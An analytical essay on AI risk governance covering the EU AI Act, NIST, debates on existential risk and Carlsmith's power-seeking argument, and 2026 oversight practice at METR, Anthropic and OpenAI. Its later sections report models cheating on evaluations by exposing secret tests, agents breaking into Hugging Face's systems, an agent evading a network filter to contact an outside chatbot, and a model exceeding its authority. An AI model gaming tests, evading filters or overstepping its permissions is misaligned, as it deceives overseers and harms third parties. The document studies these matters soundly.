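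The Act's idea of harm is broad, however. Its definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that "risk" seems to call for numbers, while fundamental rights have to be judged qualitatively. If recruitment software rejects one applicant in a thousand because of her religion, a statistician can estimate that frequency but can't calculate whether such a rejection is more or less severe than a broken wrist.

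Governments can also change which harms count. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. A fake video does as much damage whether or not the framework mentions misinformation, so this is social construction in the weak sense. But a company that follows a framework that leaves out misinformation has less reason to look for that damage.

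### Which uses count as high-risk

Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the EU AI Act as essentially product safety law, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* divides the Act's approach into four tiers.

| Tier | Example | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour | Bans it |
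| High risk | Ranking job applicants | Requires risk management, documentation and human oversight |
| Limited risk | A chatbot | Requires the company to tell people they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | Imposes few or no duties |

Legislators assigned uses to these tiers mainly by listing them. Pricing life or health insurance for individuals is on the high-risk list, for example, but pricing their car insurance is not. The Act gives no figures to show that one is more dangerous than the other. It also exempts systems built solely for military use, so a weapon that selects its own targets doesn't fall into any tier. This exemption exists because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, not because legislators found such weapons safe.

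The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if it falls within one of eight broad areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. That comparison can be hard, because an official who wanted to add a new system for schools might have to compare the harm of a wrong exam mark with the harm of a power cut.

Companies make some of these decisions too. A company can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no "significant risk" of harm, for instance because it only converts applicants' CVs into a standard format. The European Parliament's draft, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined a significant risk as one that is "significant as a result of" its severity, intensity, probability, duration and whom it can affect. This definition is circular and sets no threshold for severity or probability. Legislators left it out of the final list of definitions, so officials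 and courts will have to work out what "significant risk" means.

The EU's amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises them as later deadlines for high-risk systems, new bans, more freedom to process personal data when checking for bias, and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office, none of which redefines risk.

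Legislators can change how the law treats a risk even when the risk itself hasn't changed. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Legislators gave companies more time to comply in the summer of 2026, although recruitment software had not become safer, and job applicants will have to wait longer for protection.

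Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes that two new bans, on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, apply from 2 December 2026. In January 2026, regulators in several countries began investigating Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after users made sexualised pictures of real women with it. Legislators may have added the bans because they had learned how common the harm was, rather than because their values had changed, but the text of a law doesn't show which happened.

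### Who decides how much risk may remain

Under Article 9 of the Act, a company that makes a high-risk system has to reduce the system's risks until the risk that remains "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgement. For most of the listed uses, the company checks its own compliance before it sells the system, so in practice it judges first. National authorities can inspect the system later and act against it if it poses a risk, even if it complies with the rules.

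NIST leaves more to the organisation. Its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. But the people who bear the risk may be outside the organisation. If a bank's software wrongly refuses one loan in fifty, an applicant may lose a house while the bank loses only a little business. The framework recommends halting development if a risk is unacceptable, for example if it is catastrophic, but relies on the developer to recognise this.

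The Act treats the most capable general-purpose models separately. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Whether a model is included therefore depends largely on how it compares with other models. A model among the most advanced today could drop out of the category in a few years even if it could still do the same damage.

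In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help the makers of these models comply. Companies that sign it write their own criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable and have to justify them to the AI Office.

Other regulators have set limits themselves. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, suggests that workers should not face more than a one-in-1,000 chance of death a year from their jobs. For members of the public who live near a dangerous site, its limit is one in 10,000, and it regards one in a million as low enough for most people to accept. These numbers are public, so anyone can argue that they are too high. Neither the AI Act nor NIST's framework contains a comparable number. One reason is that a limit is of little use when nobody can estimate the probability well, but without one, it is harder for the public to see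 how much risk a company has accepted on their behalf.

Even a conscientious company can misjudge the risk that remains, because some risks arise only when other people install and use the system. For example, a company might test tumour-detection software on scans from one type of machine, and a hospital using the software might then buy a different type of machine. The software may become less accurate even though nobody has changed it. If the radiologists have also become used to trusting it, they may miss tumours they would once have caught. The company can't discover this from its own tests, so whoever judges the remaining risk needs reports from the hospital. An engineer who approves a car's brakes has a similar problem if nobody has told her that a supplier uses machine learning in the sensors.

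### Measuring risk with numbers or by discussion

The legal scholar Ryan Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, complained early on that people were writing about AI risk without explaining what they meant. He examined 35 prominent sets of AI principles collected by Harvard researchers, plus a few newer ones. Nearly a third treated risk as central, but he thought none adequately explained how to define and measure it under uncertainty. The Toronto Declaration, a statement on human rights and machine learning, used the word "risk" 28 times in 16 pages. Canada's rules for automated decisions distinguished moderate effects, which are likely to be short-term and reversible, from high ones, which are lasting and hard to reverse, but Budish found little guidance on how to tell which effects a system would have.

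The AI Act was still a proposal when he wrote. It now defines risk, but the definition doesn't explain how to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

Budish distinguishes two ways of assessing risk. Under one, scientists measure the risk and politicians then decide what to do about it. Under the other, which he prefers for AI, the people affected help assess the risk, using qualitative evidence as well as figures. He argues that new technologies are hard to measure because they change quickly, have many uses and affect some groups more than others, and because researchers often lack the tools to test them.

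He uses fairness as an example. In a 2018 lecture, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan presented 21 mathematical definitions of it. Suppose a bus company receives 1,000 applications from each of two towns, and 500 applicants from the first town and 300 from the second hold a bus driver's licence. Software that makes no mistakes will invite 50 per cent of the first town's applicants to an interview and 30 per cent of the second's. This is fair if fairness means making equally few mistakes about each group, but not if it means inviting the same share of each.

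More generally, if $q$ is the share of a town's applicants who are qualified, $T$ the share of qualified applicants whom the software invites and $F$ the share of unqualified ones whom it invites by mistake, then the share of all applicants it invites is

$$I = qT + (1-q)F$$

If the software treats qualified and unqualified people the same way in both towns, the difference between the towns is

$$I_1 - I_2 = (q_1 - q_2)(T - F)$$

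The difference disappears only if the towns have equal shares of qualified applicants, or if $T$ equals $F$, in which case the software doesn't distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones. An engineer can't satisfy both definitions by improving the software, so somebody has to choose between them. Budish makes a good case for involving job applicants in that choice.

He also acknowledges that his approach has drawbacks. Discussions with many groups are slow, and different countries may reach different conclusions about the same product, which is difficult for a company that sells it in all of them. Officials can also use vague fears about safety to protect domestic industries.

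The European Union banned beef from cattle treated with certain growth hormones, and the United States challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. In 1997 a WTO panel held that a risk assessment is a scientific exercise that excludes social values, and ruled against the ban. The appeal body took a wider view in 1998. It thought an assessment could include things that scientists can't quantify in a laboratory, and should consider risk in "human societies as they actually exist". But the EU still lost, because the studies it relied on didn't adequately support the ban.

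Budish sets the two approaches further apart than he needs to. Stirling's multicriteria mapping, for instance, lets people with different values put numbers on their judgements. Budish also quotes an OECD report's argument that explicit probabilities, even subjective ones, can be scrutinised, and revised as new information arrives. His approach suits some AI risks better than others. Testers can measure how often a model breaks into a hospital's computers. Public discussion can't replace that test, but it can help decide what to do about the result.

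### Three stories about the future of AI

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) studied how three groups describe AI risk. They chose one manifesto-like text for each group and compared what the texts say about the future, society, technology and people's ability to change course.

| Text | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI | Superintelligent AI disempowers or kills everyone | An international "off switch" for AI development |
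| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen | Fear and regulation cause stagnation | Free markets and faster development |
| The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's effects on marginalised people | AI deepens existing inequality | Communities help design technology and can refuse it |

These groups disagree about both what is at stake and the probabilities. Andreessen sees slow development as a danger, and Maynard's idea of risk allows for that view.

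Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each of the three groups treats the future as largely fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They recommend a "pragmatic" approach, close to navigation, in which governments run small trials, record the harms that actually occur and revise their rules.

One text per group is a small sample. The charge of determinism is also too strong, because MIRI's prediction is conditional, like a doctor's warning that a patient will lose his leg without treatment for an infection. MIRI's call for an off switch makes sense only if people can choose to use one.

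Oldenburg and Papyshev also think that stories like these have shaped policy. They say the AI Act rests on the assumption that officials can identify risks in advance and that the categories will stay the same. But the Act lets the Commission change the high-risk list and requires companies to monitor systems after selling them. Legislators also revised the Act two years after passing it. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they haven't shown how the stories reach policymakers.

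Oldenburg and Papyshev's discussion of objections is more useful. Some people who worry about extinction argue that governments can't learn from a catastrophe that nobody survives. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that most AI failures today are visible and recoverable, so people can improve their safeguards before the stakes become too high. They compare this with nuclear safety, which improved after accidents, but leave open whether the comparison holds. Their reply has the same weakness as appeals to history, because the historical record includes only disasters that somebody survived.

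### What the academic papers leave out

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in academic writing about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases and found 233 publications. They kept 81 after removing duplicates and those that didn't fit, and at least two of the three authors read each one.

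The papers contained many comparisons between AI and people, often based on games and tests. Many writers also linked the loss of control over AI to consciousness or self-awareness, without showing how a machine would acquire either. Writers often estimated when AI would surpass people or how likely a catastrophe was. Hardly any of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on.

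The last finding is the most damaging, because a forecast of rapid progress could be wrong if chips or electricity run short. One of the few exceptions was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and declining research productivity make runaway growth in machine intelligence unlikely. His argument is a good model for critics because it concerns the world rather than the people who disagree with him, so later measurements can support or weaken it.

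The finding about consciousness weakens the case for concern less. A chess program can beat a person without being aware of anything, and an AI system might be able to resist being switched off in the same way. Some of the reviewed papers describe dangerous AI only by what it can do, such as planning, persuading people and breaking into computers.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. Their review shows that many of the papers argue badly, but it doesn't establish this conclusion, because a badly argued claim can still be true. They also acknowledge that their databases don't contain every scientific view and that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so some of the best arguments on both sides may be missing from their review.

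They also worry that attention to distant catastrophes draws resources away from addressing present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a related claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about catastrophic AI risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show how governments divide their budgets.

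### Why the origin of a claim doesn't settle its truth

Bareis and colleagues advise readers to ask whether people who warn about AI have a personal, financial or political interest in doing so. They note that AI companies can attract attention by describing their products as dangerously powerful. The question is sensible, but a warning can be true even if the person giving it benefits. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, even though some chemical companies could profit from replacing them.

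A simple calculation shows how much an interest should matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and then hears a warning about it. If $D$ means that the system is dangerous and $W$ that somebody issues a warning, her new odds are

$$\frac{P(D \mid W)}{P(\text{not } D \mid W)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(W \mid \text{not } D)}$$

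An independent tester might warn about 80 per cent of dangerous systems and 10 per cent of safe ones. Its warning is then eight times as likely if a system is dangerous, and should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of danger from 10 per cent to about 47 per cent. A company that calls every product dangerous to impress investors would have issued the warning whether or not the product was dangerous. A reader who discovers this motive should ignore the warning and keep her estimate at 10 per cent, rather than lower it to zero.

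Oldenburg and Papyshev trace today's warnings about superintelligence to speculation by earlier writers, including the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. This history helps explain why people found the idea familiar when chatbots arrived, but it doesn't settle whether Good was right, which depends on what machines can do.

An idea's social origins can still affect which risks people investigate. If AI companies fund most of the research on AI safety, researchers may study dangers that companies find convenient to discuss and neglect others. The public will then know too little about the neglected dangers, as it did about lead when the petrol industry funded the research. That is a good reason to fund independent research into them, but it doesn't show that the dangers studied with company money are imaginary.

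### Extinction as a question of fact

MIRI argues that a superintelligent system whose goals conflict with people's interests would be able to destroy humanity, and might do so as a side effect of pursuing another goal. People who share this view would say that it is a claim about how such systems behave, which can't be settled by studying the people who believe it. If they are right, everyone is in danger, including people who think the fear is a product of Silicon Valley's culture.

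The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out one version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided it into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, act strategically and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
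| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unwanted ways than to build attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This leads to humanity losing power permanently | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

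or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Bareis and colleagues object that such numbers seem more objective than they are. The objection is fair, since there are no records of earlier superintelligent systems to check the numbers against. Halving every estimate in the table would give 0.08 per cent, a sixty-fourth of Carlsmith's result. The calculation also covers only one route to catastrophe, and Kaplan and Garrick would have wanted a row for the others.

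But the table lets a critic say which step she rejects. Thorstad's argument about physical limits is relevant to the first step. Researchers can gather some evidence on the third by testing whether training stops today's systems from pursuing goals that nobody gave them. The last step is partly a question of values, because people can disagree about whether an AI-controlled future would necessarily be bad. The other steps are mainly about what people and machines will do. Their probabilities may only be degrees of belief, as the best case for the strong sense of "socially constructed" suggests, but people can still support them with better or worse evidence.

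### Claims that the danger is negligible

People who dismiss the danger have interests too, though this doesn't show that the danger is real. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which could lose money if governments slowed development. A scholar who studies bias in today's systems may compete for funding with people who study future ones.

Andreessen's reasons matter more than his investments. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that AI is a machine and is no more likely than a toaster to come alive and want to kill people. This argument treats being alive as essential to being dangerous, a weakness Bareis and colleagues also found in many of the warnings. A guided missile isn't alive and doesn't hate anyone, but it can pursue a target. A better argument for dismissing the danger would show that engineers can reliably control what AI systems pursue, or that people could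 always stop a system that went wrong.

Anyone who calls a risk negligible also has to decide how small is small enough. Suppose, for simplicity, that Carlsmith's catastrophe would kill everyone and that the risk is spread evenly over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070. His original estimate of 5 per cent then works out at about one in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests for the public. The halved estimates work out at about one in 60,000 a year, which is within the limit but more than ten times the one in a million that the regulator considers low enough for most people to accept.

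## What AI oversight has done in practice

A regulator could hold an AI company to a limit like one death in a million only if someone could measure how dangerous its models are. Nobody can measure that directly, so testers measure what a model can do, and companies state in advance which abilities will lead them to take stricter precautions. By 2026 both methods had a record that outsiders could examine.

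### Three scores for the same model

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit research group that tests AI models, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep working.

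To find it, METR compares how long software tasks take skilled people with how often the model completes them, and fits a curve. In simplified form, if $p$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ hours, and $h$ is the time horizon, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

The number $\beta$ describes how quickly the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half.

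GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its draft answers that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark them. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts.

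| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks.

An invented example shows how a few decisions can have such a large effect. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if the tester discards those attempts, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. With $\beta$ equal to 1, the time horizon is

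$$h = 16 \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

which gives about 11, 32 and 64 hours. Reclassifying four attempts has multiplied the result by six.

The best way to score cheating depends on what the tester wants to know. A firm that needs working software should count a faked answer as a failure, but someone who worries that a model could break out of a secure computer has reason to count an exploit as a skill. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

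This is social construction in the weak sense, much like the choice between deaths per ton and deaths per miner. Whether the model extracted the hidden code is a matter of fact, and METR could calculate all three figures from the same attempts. Much of the uncertainty also comes from missing data rather than from values. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the longest informative tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. More long tasks would narrow the interval even if people never agreed about cheating.

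METR still had to reach a conclusion, and it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which was probably the best it could do, but those scores came from OpenAI, whose model it was testing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would have put it well ahead of Opus.

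METR also found it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. Incident counts would then be less reliable. If a company's monitors report 20 incidents in a year, the true number is about 22 if they catch 90 per cent of incidents, but 200 if they catch only 10 per cent. The planners on the Thames don't have this problem, because sea levels don't adapt to avoid measurement.

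### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was an adaptive plan of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

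Part of the plan worked. Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the policy's first version.

Anthropic found it much harder than expected to tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. The models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon, so Anthropic couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such trials finish. In a log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) described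 a similar problem with automated AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but admitted that reaching this conclusion took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If it stopped while careless rivals continued, Anthropic said, they would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also cited ambiguous thresholds, slow governments, and safeguards that no company could build alone.

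The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), commits the company to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In one, Anthropic has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. In the other, all its close competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched their precautions. If some close competitors are careless, which is when outsiders would most want a firm promise, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a delay, but the policy doesn't require one.

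Anthropic's argument about rivals could be right, but only if those rivals are less careful and wouldn't follow its example, and if Anthropic makes AI safer by staying among the leaders. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic thezvi says he thinks the company has largely replaced hard commitments with its own judgement that the benefits exceed the risks. He adds that breaking a commitment openly is better than breaking it silently.

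Anthropic has also kept revising the remaining thresholds. One way to cross the threshold for automated AI research is for progress in AI to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, a ninefold improvement in total. At double the speed, two years of progress would happen in one, which is an improvement of

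$$9^2 = 81$$

times, not 18 times. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would look at the overall speed of progress and not only at how much AI had contributed. If a shortage of chips would have halved the speed, and automation restored it to normal, automation would have doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed.

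Anthropic's reason is sensible, since steady progress is less alarming than accelerating progress. But Anthropic both decides what the trigger means and would have to act on it. Its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. Anthropic publishes each version with a list of the changes, so critics can at least see what has changed.

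### OpenAI's pauses and restricted release

OpenAI slowed its model development in August 2026. It gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework.

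OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks, while OpenAI strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI had also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then allowed this again case by case. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety.

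OpenAI also set itself a rule with specific deadlines. Automated monitors check what its advanced models do while using tools, and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The target of about an hour for noticing and responding to a problem may be too long if a program can copy stolen data in minutes, but it is far shorter than the decades that London's planners need. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

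OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI can still withdraw a customer's access, which it couldn't do if it had published the model's weights. The release therefore resembles the staged release in the earlier calculation, and it too depends on a warning coming before the damage is done.

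The Press Trust of India reported that, three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. At the end of September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority.

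OpenAI made each of these decisions itself. Accounts differ on who inside the company was responsible for such decisions. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety.

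### Stopping and steering

Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI paused on its own six months later, which counts against that claim, but the evidence is limited because a company can stop for two weeks without losing its place to a rival. A year-long pause would be a much better test. OpenAI's pauses don't refute Maynard's stronger remark that people can only steer AI, because they were temporary.

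The pauses also combined navigation with control. OpenAI changed course in response to what it observed, but it had defined the Critical level before Astra reached it, and its 30-minute rule is also a fixed limit. If the company had only promised to keep learning, an employee who wanted to stop a training run would first have had to convince others.

OpenAI made its first correction, tightening its research systems, only after its agents had broken into those of another company, Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test. In the September incident, the network filter failed even after a month of improvements, but OpenAI detected the failure and stopped the run.

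### Resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should spend less effort restricting AI and more preparing for its misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend resilience, which means taking steps in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. They oppose "nonproliferation", or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning the publication of model weights.

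A thief can use AI to write an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. Reading public profiles and writing a persuasive message are each innocent on their own, so the model can't tell whether its user is a marketer or a thief. If the model's developer blocks all such requests, it also blocks marketers. Email filters and staff training work regardless of who wrote the message or whether they used AI.

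The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from May 2026, argues that restrictions can gain only a few months. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known, and freely available models are only months behind the best. The paper points out that programmers have long had free tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match, and that these came to be used mainly for defense. It admits that the early internet was a rough period, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

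A few months can matter a lot, however. Suppose hospitals need six months to repair their software, and a restricted release keeps a new hacking ability from criminals for four. The hospitals are then exposed for two months. If the government pays for more engineers and cuts the repairs to three months, the hospitals finish a month before criminals gain the ability. Without the restriction, even the faster repairs would leave them exposed for three months. In this example, avoiding exposure takes both restriction and resilience.

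Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing about AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. They argue that a system would have to prove itself in less important settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly, for example, would be shut down and redesigned. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which was supposed to be the less important setting. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly reply that OpenAI then stopped and redesigned its systems, which was possible because the damage was recoverable.

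They also allow that they may be wrong. They call measures such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection "no regret" policies, because these help whether or not AI becomes uncontrollable. They recommend more caution with policies that could make a superintelligent system harder to control, such as encouraging companies to publish their models, and want governments to be ready to change policy. *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's gradual start doesn't show that it will keep resembling earlier technologies, but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that defenders can't safely slow down precisely because AI is not normal.

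### Pacing and halting

Supporters of pacing want companies to slow down when their models improve faster than their safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the August pause on these grounds and called for the industry to agree on safety standards. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the independent evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

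Independent evaluators could help with ambiguous thresholds, because they would see more than METR did. They would help less with competition between companies. Two companies that agree to slow down may speed up again if a third overtakes them, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise.

Fraza's *OpenAI призупинила тестування штучного інтелекту через нові ризики* reports that US senator Bernie Sanders called in August 2026 for a pause in developing the most powerful AI models, warning that their developers could be losing control of the technology. MIRI goes further and proposes an international off switch.

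Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. A supporter of a halt can accept the comparison and still point out that the measurements could have confirmed an impact, in which case people would have needed time to respond. If training the next model could itself cause the disaster, it makes sense to do the research before training it.

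The main objection to a halt is that somebody has to enforce it. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, an article about the AI safety expert David Krueger, warns that strict limits would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private companies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that authority to grow, because as training becomes cheaper, a government would have to watch more people to keep a halt effective. This is a serious drawback and a reason to doubt that a halt would last. But a halt may still be necessary, and a government can lift one more easily than anyone can recall a published model.

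### Safety outside the model

The same model can be more dangerous in one country than in another. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how vulnerable a country is, how well it could cope immediately after a shock, and how well it is adapting over the longer term. For cyberattacks, the indicators might include how much the country relies on digital services, how quickly organisations repair known flaws, and how many security specialists it is training.

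A study that applied the framework to Australia found opportunities for improvement, such as larger stockpiles for health emergencies. It couldn't determine whether Australia was prepared enough, because nobody had defined what enough would be. Many of its sources were international rankings, and a country can rank first while every country is badly prepared. The study acknowledges that the framework is not neutral. People have to choose what level of preparation is adequate, just as they have to choose what level of risk is acceptable.

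*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the study of industrial disasters to AI. It argues that safety is a property of the whole system of people, machines and organisations, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. In one American example, software chose patients for extra medical care using past spending as a measure of illness. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but missed it in the measure they chose, and a better score on a standard test would not have revealed the mistake.

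Kroll and colleagues also argue that in disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, somebody knew about the danger beforehand, but the organisation failed to act. This partly undermines the usual case for navigation, which is that nobody can predict what a new technology will do. Better forecasting and more monitoring won't help if the people who know about a hazard can't get anyone to stop.

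They reject the idea of existential risk from AI because they think it distracts from how accidents happen in real systems. This rejection doesn't follow from the rest of their argument, since an AI company is also a system of people and machines under pressure to hurry. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of accident they describe.

Each position depends on assumptions about how much warning people will get and whether they could recover from a mistake.

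| Position | Warning time | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Defenders can prepare before dangerous abilities spread | Society can recover from the attacks that succeed |
| Pacing | Companies notice a danger while a pause of weeks or months would still help | They can contain the models they have already trained or released |
| Halt | A warning may come too late, so people have to act without one | Some harms are permanent |
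| Whole-system safety | Someone sees the hazard in time and can make others act | Accidents leave people able to learn from them |

A government can take different positions on different dangers. Banks can recover from fraud, and they see new kinds of it every week, so resilience is a good approach to fraud. Nobody could take back a published model that helps people make biological weapons, so a firm limit on publishing one is more attractive.

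### What navigation would require of oversight

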